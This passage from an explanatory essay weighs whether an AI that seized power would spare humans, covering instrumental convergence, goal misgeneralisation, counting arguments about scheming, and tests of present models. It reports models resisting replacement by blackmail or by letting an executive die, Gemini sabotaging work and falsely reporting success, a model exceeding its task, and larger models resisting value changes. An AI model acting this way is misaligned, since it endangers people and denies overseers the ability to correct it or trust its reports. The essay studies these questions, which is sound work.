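However, an AI could be extremely persistent and still have a goal that it could finish. Stockfish has nothing left to do after checkmate, and o1's task was over once it had the text.

The MIRI essay makes two more technical arguments about this. One concerns *satisficers*, agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with a 95% chance of producing a thousand paperclips. A small factory would be enough, but so would a second AI that turned as much of the world as possible into paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that a satisficer might build a successor that isn't a satisficer, or modify itself so that it no longer is one. But it also might not, since its goal gives it no reason to prefer the successor to the factory. We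 could rely on its restraint only if it also cared about avoiding the damage the successor would do.

The other argument is that an AI may have many desires. If training gave it a hundred, a few power stations might be enough to satisfy 99 of them. But if more energy would always help it satisfy the last one a little better, that desire alone would be enough to make it want a Dyson swarm. Yudkowsky thinks at least one desire would probably be like this, because a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort.

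AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* accepts that agents that maximise something will soon want control of everything that could help them do it. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they would conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects. However, the essay expresses doubt that real AIs will be goal-directed in this way.

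A goal with a limit doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips could never be completely certain that it had them, so it might keep using more energy to count and guard them. But once it was 99.9999% certain, more certainty could add at most a millionth of the goal's total value, and any other desire that mattered more than that could make it stop. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be much harder to satisfy, because it would lose half of what it wanted if it gave up half of its resources.

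### From seeking power to leaving nobody alive

An agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Humans and a misaligned AI would want different things and would not defer to each other, so the AI could not gain power without taking some from humans, but people can lose power without losing their lives.

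Clark argues that an AI that regards its goal as settled is less likely to achieve it if people can override the AI, and that this holds for almost any goal. The AI therefore has a reason to make an override less likely. It could kill the people who might override it, but it could also comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions. Its choice would depend on the disadvantages of each option. After a takeover, people could no longer override the AI, so this reason to kill them would largely disappear, unless the AI feared that they would build a rival.

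A general preference for keeping options open could even count slightly in humanity's favour. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for a robot in a room with a vase, most reward functions would favour not breaking the vase immediately, because the robot could not undo the damage. Extinction is also irreversible, while an AI that spared people could still kill them later. Gallow adds that a world without other agents might give an AI fewer choices to make. But the land and energy that people use would also give the AI options, and it might value those much more.

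The conclusion that nobody would survive requires further claims about what the AI wants and how it would act on Earth. Either its projects would have to grow until people could no longer live here, or it would have to see the survivors as a threat worth removing. It would also have to lack a strong enough reason to spare them. Instrumental convergence supports the claim about growth, but it can't rule out such a reason, because it concerns only what agents with very different goals have in common.

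## Why is it so hard to say what its goals would be?

Whether an AI would have a reason to spare people depends on its particular goals, which can't be inferred from instrumental convergence. Developers may not know these goals even though they train the AI, because they only choose which behaviour to reward, and an AI can behave exactly as they want for reasons they never intended.

### Different goals can look the same in training

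Training software repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers inside an AI to improve its score on some task. Nobody writes a goal into those numbers. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same score, so the score doesn't determine which one the AI learns.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. Their agents were tiny compared with today's models, but the example shows the mechanism clearly. The player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent trying to reach the coin would have scored the same as one trying to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally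 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an AI in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how little the coin mattered. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a program that ignored the screen and made random rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.5%.

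This problem was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, and they could build levels where those goals led to different behavior. With a superintelligence, developers would need to shape how it acts once nobody can stop it, and they can't let it take over the world as part of its training. They could simulate a takeover, but that would only help if the AI couldn't tell that it was a simulation.

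Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to the worry about power. The agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys had, in effect, become a goal in itself rather than just a means of opening chests. An AI trained on tasks where money or computing power helped might similarly come to pursue them for their own sake.

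Correct feedback would not necessarily solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when different goals fit the training situation equally well, training may produce the wrong one. For example, an AI that earns rewards for honest answers may instead learn to predict what its evaluators will accept, even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. These two goals lead to different answers only when the AI knows something the evaluators don't. Real feedback also contains mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at getting the answers right.

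### Sugar, sucralose and the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to make the same point. Ancestors who found energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave people a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. This made little difference until people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) applies the analogy to AI. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they reward outward signs of help, such as people's approval. An AI with much more power than it had in training might get approval by drugging people. Or it might have picked up an odd preference that it could best satisfy with something as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

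On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty foods led early humans to eat healthily, and only became a problem once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, today's helpful AIs might have goals that only differ noticeably from ours once the AIs have better technology.

Critics say that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals go through billions of steps of learning during their lives, but all of that learning is lost when they die. Natural selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Pope was arguing against a different claim, about sudden jumps in ability, but his point also applies to goals. Genes can only roughly set up a brain in advance, while training adjusts an AI's whole network in response to what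 the AI has just done. This should allow much finer control over what the AI learns to want.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has a purpose and can change course when the results disappoint. People have bred dogs that are reliably friendly to them. They have also bred dogs that can hardly breathe, but they could see it happening. A breeder would be in a worse position if his animals were cleverer than he was and knew what he was selecting for.

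A third objection is that we no longer need the analogy. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on it to estimating the casualties in Ukraine from figures for a broad class of wars, when there is direct evidence about that war. The analogy may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now observe how AIs behave outside their training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, likewise complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their central claim, that AIs would have very alien preferences, with this analogy rather than evidence.

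Evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want another. CoinRun shows the same thing directly in an AI. Neither can show how far a superintelligence's goals would be from human ones, and on that question evidence from actual AIs should count for more than an analogy with evolution. But no AI has yet held power over humanity, so we have to extrapolate from even the best evidence about present models.

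### Goals might change after training

Most agents, like the AI that counts sand, have a reason to keep their current goals, and that reason is clearest for an AI with only one goal. But suppose training leaves an AI wanting both to obey people and to make them healthy. These goals rarely conflict while the AI is weak. If it became able to cure every disease, including in people who refused treatment, it would have to decide which goal mattered more, and its training might never have settled that. Two AIs with the same training could decide differently because they thought about different cases first.

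The AI that took over might also be a distant descendant of the one people trained. MIRI notes that digital systems are much easier to redesign than brains, so AIs could modify themselves far more quickly and deeply than humans can. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe AIs helping build better AIs, which then help build the next ones. They think this may already have begun with AI coding agents.

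Each AI in such a chain would have to give its successor the right goals, which is the same problem its own developers faced. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving a goal, the goal would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty handovers. At 99.9% per handover, it would have a 98% chance. A very capable AI might well reach the higher figure, but less capable AIs earlier in the chain could already have changed the goal.

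### Nobody knows how a superintelligence would be trained

Knowing how an AI was trained makes its goals partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 small agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, in most cases one object and then another. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects, for 276 different pairs. The training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences about new objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

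Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, but their preferences also depended on their training history. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second, and reversing the order of the targets could change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicted the agents' preferences well from training history alone.

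No one has trained a superintelligence yet, so there is no training history to put into such a model. Today's leading AI systems learn to predict human writing and then go through several more stages, some of which reward them for completing tasks. Future developers could rely much more on the later stages, or use a method nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligence that mostly taught itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, might learn far less from people than today's chatbots do.

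### Counting possible goals

Some people conclude from this uncertainty that the AI's goals would almost certainly be fatal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that criticises this reasoning, summarises it roughly as follows. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training aims for those goals, the AI will probably end up with a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think training is very unlikely to produce one of the few sets of desires that suit human beings.

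The argument seems to rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any of the possibilities should treat them all as equally likely. But there are many ways to divide up the possibilities, and they give different answers.

| How to divide the possibilities | Cases in which people survive | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals leave room for people, or they don't | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
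| The AI cares about people or doesn't, and wants unlimited resources or doesn't; people die only if it doesn't care and wants everything | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| A thousand specific goals, one of which leaves room for people | 1 of 1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| A thousand specific ways of sparing people, and one category for killing everyone | 1,000 of 1,001 | 99.9% |

Someone who knew nothing about how AIs get their goals would have no grounds for preferring the third row or the last. The last row looks like cheating because it divides survival into many cases and groups all the fatal goals together, but the third row does the reverse.

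The chance that an AI has a friendly goal depends on the process that produces its goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, an old problem in probability. It asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Picking the line's two ends at random gives 1/3, picking its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint at random gives 1/4. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the line is chosen.

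Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried to show that counting gives the wrong answer for neural networks in particular. They were replying to AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's counting argument about *schemers*, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while they wait for a chance to pursue others. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still do well in training, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers than honest AIs.

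Belrose and Pope argued that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can never learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two numbers of up to four digits. That leaves 99,999,008 other sums, and the network could give any of 19,999 answers to each. Almost every rule that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong, yet the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately made networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training doesn't find such networks. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising on its own was perhaps 0.1% or less.

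Defenders of the counting argument replied that it was meant to give more weight to the possibilities that training is likely to find, probably the simpler ones. "Add the two numbers" is a far shorter rule than a list of a hundred million arbitrary answers, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

But a weighted count can give almost any answer, depending on the weights. Suppose there is one friendly goal and a thousand unfriendly ones, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. The friendly goal's probability is about one in a million if it takes ten more bits to describe than each of the others, and about one half if it takes ten fewer. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing which goals are simple for a neural network, and we can't learn that by counting goals.

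Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that learning a goal differs from learning addition. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, and training corrects it. But a cunning AI could give the right answers whatever its goal, because behaving well would be the best way to get through training with that goal intact. Training would then not rule out any goal, and far more of the possible goals are useless than helpful. Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts somewhat against it, and that the number of possible goals would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to think AIs would not scheme in this way. The argument therefore depends on whether powerful AIs would understand their training well enough to fake good behavior, and would have formed a goal worth faking it for.

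Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think there needn't be an answer where nearly all the black dots are flies, because evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. This is fair while the frog stays in its pond. But in a room full of black beads, it will either snap at them or not, and its training in the pond did not settle which. A takeover would likewise put an AI in a situation very different from those it was trained in.

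Belrose and Pope's main evidence is that networks usually generalise the way people want. This evidence is somewhat weaker if we assume a takeover has already happened, because an AI that has seized power from its developers has clearly failed to generalise that way in at least one respect. But that doesn't make the rest of its goals random. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to the right one. It ran to the right, which had always worked, rather than doing something unrelated like hunting monsters. A misaligned superintelligence would probably also want things related to what earned it rewards in training. It is harder to say whether those things would include living people, because a related goal can be met by a substitute, as sucralose can satisfy a taste for sugar.

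In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals, unless someone built a lot of very specific information into that space. The author replied that most possible genomes for a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a training process that makes "don't kill us" equally common among AIs. Training does build in specific information, and most of it currently comes from humans.

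### Would it learn human values from human writing?

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that a language model learns human values along with human knowledge. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model that predicts what they would write also reproduces their judgements. If asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will produce something like "morally wrong", because that is what usually follows. If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will describe machines and materials and will not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step.

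The values a model learns in this way are numerous and often inconsistent. Heylighen considers this an advantage because competing values keep one another from being taken to extremes. People, for example, want to eat and to lose weight, and to help themselves and others. He also argues that a mind with a single overriding goal could not cope with the real world. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are about 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, so no computer could work out which one best serves a goal. An intelligent system needs a learned sense of what is relevant, and in his view that sense already contains values. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

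His argument about computation proves less than he claims. No computer can examine every possible game of chess either, but Stockfish pursues a single goal and beats every human player because it has good methods for deciding which moves are worth considering. An AI could also know what is relevant to people without caring about it. A model that can predict what a kind person would write can also predict what a tyrant would write, and later training determines which of the two it resembles more often. Researchers can measure how closely present models' choices match the values they express.

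Heylighen believes that AIs would not want power, because natural selection never gave them a drive to survive or dominate, and their goals come from their users. If AIs took over anyway, either he was wrong about that or they sought power as a means to some task. But he could still be right that their values were many and partly human, which would matter a great deal for human survival. Just as one insatiable desire in a hundred could make an AI want a Dyson swarm, one desire that favours living people would give it a reason to spare them. If each of the hundred independently had a 1% chance of being such a desire, the chance of at least one would be 63%. If each had a 0.01% chance, it would be only 1%. Desires that come from the same training would not be independent, but the calculation shows why people who expect AIs to have many values tend to be more hopeful than people who expect one.

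### Would great intelligence bring moral insight?

Another reason for hope applies however the AI was trained. If a superintelligence is better than humans at all kinds of reasoning, it should be better at moral reasoning too, and might see for itself that killing everyone is wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has noted that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception, but most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

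Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines the philosophical versions of this idea. Müller and Cannon argue that if humans can ask themselves whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence must be able to do so too, and would realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing above all else. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. He cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He claims only that morality might come with high general intelligence by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

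Dung answers that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no reason to, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. People do sometimes revise their deepest aims, and Dung offers two explanations. People's final goals may be drives such as breathing and eating, which they don't revise, or humans may differ from AIs in being able to revise their final goals. The second explanation seems better, because people have given up food and even their lives for things they came to believe in. But if humans can revise their final goals, we can't be sure that AIs couldn't.

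Olle Häggström has pointed out one way that knowing what is right could lead a superintelligence to care about it. Suppose that there are objective moral truths (*moral realism*) and that a superintelligence could discover them. Suppose also that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it (*moral internalism*). Then a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally.

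The argument needs both realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks the real figure is lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

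Dung argues that even the strong version would not protect anyone. Internalists accept that some people can discuss ethics expertly and feel no pull to act on it, but they say that such people are not making genuine moral judgements. An internalist would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Dung remarks, "This is not comforting". The theory is about whether the AI's statements count as moral judgements, and it can't change how the AI behaves.

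He adds a positive argument from *reinforcement learning*, which trains an AI by rewarding it for results. Developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one, and game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles forever because that happened to earn points. CoinRun complicates this a little, because the goal an agent learns may not match the reward. But in both cases, skill placed little limit on the goal. Dung leaves open whether the same would be true of an AI that had to solve the whole range of complicated real-world problems. If some goals made such an AI impossible to train, intelligence would limit which goals it could have.

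An AI that understood morality and was motivated to act on it still might not save people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that the true morality would also have to be good for humans when AIs applied it. An AI that followed Kant would have to treat every reasoning being as an end in itself, so it couldn't kill people, but it might not care whether they flourished. A utilitarian AI would want people to be happy but might find that other beings could produce more happiness from the same energy.

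*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It gives AI and humans "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. If they aren't, it suggests that AIs might still adopt the values that evolution gave humans. It also accepts that an AI guided by objective morality would follow it even if its designers disapproved. Such an AI is one of the few kinds that could take power against its designers' wishes but refuse, on moral grounds, to kill anyone.

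## What do tests of present models show about how they value human lives?

No present model has had the power to decide whether humanity survives. But researchers can ask models whose lives they would choose to save, and can test them in invented situations where a person is an obstacle to the model's goal.

### Whose lives would it rather save?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. By repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options, the researchers found how often a model preferred one outcome to another. They then gave every outcome x an average value μx and a spread σx, choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers:

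P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the gap between two values into a probability, which is 50% if the values are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

A single scale described most of the largest models' choices well, because they gave circular answers in less than 1% of cases. A model's answers are circular if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, which no single scale can fit.

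To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from different groups. The value of N lives closely followed the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which the model values them equally. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

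These rates can sound more extreme than the choices they are calculated from. If a is the same for both groups, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), which is large if nationality has a big effect on the value the model assigns to an outcome, but also if the number of people saved has a very small effect. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds only 0.2 to an outcome's value, that saving Japanese people rather than the same number of Americans also adds 0.2, and that every spread is 1. The exchange rate is then ten Americans to one Japanese person, but the model would choose Japanese people over an equal number of Americans only 56% of the time.

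For human survival, how a model ranks nationalities matters less than whether it values people being alive at all, and on this scale more lives are better than fewer. But the scale is logarithmic, so a fall from eight billion people to eight million is no worse than a fall from a thousand people to one. An AI that really had these values would want to keep some people, but it might not try very hard to keep most of them. However, answering short questions is very different from making decisions about the whole species.

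### Do the preferences hold up?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside software logs. But the model still had to favour one option each time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without, on questions about saving people from different countries. The hierarchy of countries appeared on the scale without the midpoint.

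A forced choice shouldn't make an indifferent model appear to rank some lives above others. Such a model would pick at random or always pick "A", and either way it would choose each option 50% of the time on average once the options are swapped. But a forced choice can expose a slight leaning that the model would override if it could answer that all lives count equally. A superintelligence would usually have that third option. The results also depend on the exact wording, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions when one critic rephrased the question.

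Even a stable ranking might have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They worked out how each model ranked a set of outcomes, most of which were numbers of lives saved by country, religion or animal species. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to build them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or bottom third of its ranking.

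Three AI judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the results. Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful. That work won 40.5% of the time against work done for a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

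A conscientious writer might do their best whatever the prize, so this doesn't prove that the rankings never affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals. An AI that ran the world would be choosing between outcomes, which is more like giving advice on donations than polishing an essay. Still, a model that ranks Japanese lives above American ones isn't necessarily trying to bring anything about. The models' reluctance to help with harm is better evidence of a value they act on, because it changed what they produced.

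### How easily does hostility appear?

Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a small amount of bad training could make a well-behaved model hostile to people. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying computer code with security holes and not mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about humanity, but afterwards the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o and a version trained on secure code gave almost none. Training on insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for it for a class on computer security, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have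 been what mattered.

Later experiments found the effect in some models and not in others. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's large Qwen models. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no effect in a smaller Qwen model, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that the effect appeared only in the coding versions of two older model families. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, although they may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

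*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models on thirteen harmful datasets, points out that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways. A model with a rate of 20% didn't necessarily wish people harm in a fifth of its answers, since some of those answers might be lies or reckless advice.

Further training seems to repair the damage, but not completely. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained the damaged GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and its rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions fell almost to zero. But some of the hostile answers came back when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad training, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the problem was solved.

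The models only said that AIs should rule, and did not try to take power. The researchers had also chosen the bad examples deliberately. But if training on a few thousand pieces of code can change what a model says about humanity, its goodwill towards people is connected to many other habits, and a developer could damage it by accident while training something else. The same connections could also help people, if good training in one area spread to others.

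### Letting a person die

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what models would do to someone who threatened them. Its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

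A harsher version trapped the executive in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. This triggered an automatic call to the emergency services, which the model could cancel. Its instructions were to cancel calls only for drills and false alarms. In at least some runs, most of the models tested cancelled the call and left him to die when he planned to replace them and his plans conflicted with a goal they had been given.

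The researchers called this setup extremely contrived. A real company would be unlikely to give an AI sole control over an emergency alarm, and the story made the executive's death an obvious way for the model to keep its job. A model trained on fiction might have continued the plot it thought the author wanted. But in a version of the blackmail test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in only 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested, which counts against the explanation that it was continuing a story.

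The scenario is more relevant to killing during a takeover than to killing afterwards, because the executive threatened the model only while he could still replace it.

Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, none since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples quite unlike the test, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. In another experiment, training on documents about the character Claude should have and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

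These are scores on a known test, and the company warns that its methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail test after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

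### What newer models do wrong

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI at a fictional research project learns that its colleagues are about to remove another model's ability to say that it doesn't consent to training. The AI has already objected without success. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them, for example by replacing a crucial file with zeros and reporting that all had gone well. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, though many openly blocked or changed the work without permission. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced misbehaviour, so these rates can't show how often it happens in ordinary use or which model is worst.

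In this scenario, Gemini deceived people because it thought they were wronging another AI, not because it was trying to hurt anybody. This danger is different from the one in the server room, since here an AI could act against its operators out of something like conscience.

A real incident in 2026 was closer to carelessness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Heylighen expects the practical danger to be of this kind, with an AI inadvertently harming other people while pursuing its user's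 goal. An indifferent superintelligence would similarly kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, but on a far larger scale.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how they would act outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this suspicion appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5.

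### From present models to a superintelligence

The hopeful view is that models already show some concern for people, and that this concern will probably last if developers keep building on it. Some trends are encouraging. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, though there were exceptions. Larger models also had more similar values, perhaps because they had learned from much the same human writing. If their concern for people comes from that writing, a still larger model trained on it might share the concern. Anthropic also found that models which started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others through later reinforcement learning.

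Developers already rely on a short version of this inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with its earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents in detail, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from misalignment is still low. But he was assessing one new model, and after many such steps models could be very different from today's. The risk report itself lists the possibility that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

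Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour now is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It could have many reasons for acting nicely that would not lead it to look after people once it could reshape the world. A chatbot's options are mostly to help, refuse or give a bad answer, and helping may be the best way to get almost anything it wants. A superintelligence could get things that no chatbot can, and people would flourish only if that were part of the outcome it most preferred among those it could bring about.

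Easy tests can't settle whether an AI cares about people, because an AI that doesn't may pass them almost as often. Suppose, for illustration, that a caring AI behaves well in 99% of ordinary tests and an AI that wants something else behaves well in 98%. If the tests are independent, a hundred good results would multiply the odds that the AI cares by only 2.8. But if the uncaring AI behaved well just half the time in tests that gave it wider options, while the caring AI still did so 99% of the time, ten good results would multiply the odds by more than 900. The most useful tests are therefore those in which the AI believes it could get something it wants at people's expense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

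A small change of this kind has already happened, when chatbots became agents that could use tools. Anthropic says that nearly all of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for models that only talked but not for ones that could read someone's email and act on it. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, because models that were polite in conversation proved capable of blackmail when they had more ways to pursue their goals. But Anthropic noticed the problem and found training that worked beyond the situations it covered. This success is a reason for hope as long as new powers arrive gradually and people can still correct the AI, but a much weaker one once an AI has enough power to prevent correction. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which would help preserve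 both good and bad values.

An AI that passed its tests and then took over would have misled people about something important, but it might otherwise have decent values, as Gemini apparently did when it deceived its colleagues to protect another model. However, none of these experiments required a model to give up anything real to keep alive people who were neither useful nor dangerous to it.

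## How much would it cost an AI to leave humans alive?

An AI that kept people alive after a takeover would give up at least the energy they live on. The estimates below are for an AI that tries to collect as much energy as it can, first from the Sun and later from other galaxies. An AI with less ambitious goals would usually give up less.

### Sunlight

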